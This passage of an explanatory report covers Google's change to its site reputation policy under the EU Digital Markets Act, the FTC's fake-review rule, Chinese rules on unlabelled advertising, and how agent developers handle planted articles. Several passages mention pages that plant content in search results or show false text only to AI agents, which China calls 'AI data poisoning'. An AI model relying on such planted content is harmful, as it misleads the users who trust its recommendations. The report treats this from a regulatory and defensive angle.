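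The European Commission opened an investigation into Google in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on the largest technology platforms. One duty is to rank websites on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission said its monitoring had shown Google demoting news sites and other publishers when their pages included content from commercial partners. A breach of the DMA can cost a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

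Google called the investigation misguided, but in May 2026 it offered to change how it applied the policy to news sites and to make the effects on publishers more visible. It did not publish the full terms of the offer. On 28 August it announced that, from 30 August, manual actions under this policy would no longer affect the results shown to users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. They still affect the results shown to users everywhere else.

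Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) maintains that the practice harms search quality and warns that an "overbroad application" of the DMA could stop the company from dealing with real threats. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed what he called the repeal of a policy that "unfairly penalised publishers". "Repeal" is an overstatement, since Google kept the policy and changed its consequences within the EEA. The Commission said it would monitor whether the new arrangement complies with the law.

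In the EEA, Google may now separate the disputed section from the rest of the site instead, so the section gradually stops benefiting from the site's reputation. Google has also promised European site owners faster and more detailed replies to appeals, and some owners can take a dispute to mediation.

The new approach is fairer to a useful coupon section, which can still rank well if it deserves to, but it may also let spam earn money for longer. Suppose a rented page earns $1,000 a week because of its host's reputation but would earn only $100 a week on its own, and Google notices it after four weeks. A manual action that removes the page immediately limits its earnings to $4,000. If Google instead separates the section and the page's weekly income falls steadily to $100 over the next ten weeks, the page earns another $5,500. Google has not said how quickly its systems adjust, and it does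 not separate every such section automatically.

*Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes much of the DMA, predicts that the change will make it easier for poor pages to exploit a reputable host. If Google separates sections quickly, that prediction may prove wrong. The paper also argues that the policy generally did not apply to clearly distinguished advertising. But the November 2024 version applied regardless of the host's involvement, which lends some support to the publishers' complaint.

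The split could also affect AI agents that use Google's results. The same page may now rank well for a search from Dublin and badly for one from New York, so an agent might base its recommendation on different evidence depending on the location its search service reports.

### Laws against the manipulator

A search engine can punish only the sites in its results, while a regulator can fine the company that paid for the manipulation. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, issued a rule on fake reviews in August 2024 that took effect on 21 October. The rule bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who do not exist or have not used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also bans them from paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and from presenting a review site they control as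 independent. Courts can impose a penalty for each knowing violation, initially up to $51,744.

This rule clearly covers sellers who refund the price of a product in return for a five-star review. It would probably also cover parts of the linked set of pages in the experiment by Ye and colleagues if a real seller published its own "independent" review there. Shopify's buyer's guide is less likely to violate the rule because it appears on the company's own blog under its own name. False text that a site shows only to AI agents is a harder case, because the rule defines a testimonial partly by what consumers are likely to believe, and the consumer sees only the agent's summary.

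The FTC could act against fake reviews before the rule, but collecting money was difficult. In 2019 it brought its first case over paid fake reviews on an independent shopping site, against the seller of a weight-loss supplement on Amazon. The settlement included a judgment of $12.8 million, which the FTC agreed to suspend if the seller paid $50,000 and certain overdue taxes. The rule gives the agency more leverage by allowing a large penalty for each violation, but the agency still has to find the seller and collect the money.

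The FTC began enforcing the new rule in December 2025 by warning ten companies about possible violations, though it had not found that any of them had broken the rule. The same month, it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing software could generate detailed reviews from very little information. Its 2024 complaint had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive people. Without that order, the legal risk falls more heavily on businesses that use fake reviews than on the makers of software that can write them.

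China's rules are broader in one respect, because an unlabelled paid article can break them even if every statement in it is true. The country's Advertising Law requires advertising to be recognizable as such, and in August 2024 its market regulator published a guide that applies this requirement to unlabelled online content promoting goods or services. Investigators may struggle to prove that a vague claim about an ordinary product, such as "best for beginners", is false. Under this rule they would not have to, but they would still have to show that the article was advertising.

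On 30 April 2026, about six weeks after the Apollo-9 broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, launched a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. It published bulletins on 6 July and 2 September. The second called malicious marketing through GEO a form of "AI data poisoning".

According to *GEOHunter*, these measures target individual GEO firms and articles, not the networks of accounts that publish placements on a large scale. Its data end in October, too soon to judge the effect of the September bulletin.

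### Ignoring a page and removing it

An agent developer that discovers a planted article can make its own product ignore it, but cannot remove it from another company's index. The developer can report the page to Google, as anyone can, but Google says it uses these reports to improve its spam detection and does not promise to act on each one. The developer can also ask the site that hosts the article to delete it, or complain to a regulator, but cannot force either to act.

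A search engine's penalty reaches much further than a decision by one agent developer. GSQi notes that a site demoted in a spam update can also lose visibility in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and in ChatGPT when it draws on Google's results. A developer's decision does not affect the search engine or other agents, so if ten developers buy results from the same index, each has to detect the article separately.

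An agent's decision to ignore a page is also less visible to the page's owner. Google notifies a publisher of a manual action, and the publisher can appeal. When an assistant skips an honest review site because it resembles a planted one, the publisher may notice only a drop in readers and may not know which company to ask. When one developer blocks a planted article, the article stays in the shared index, where every other agent can still retrieve it.
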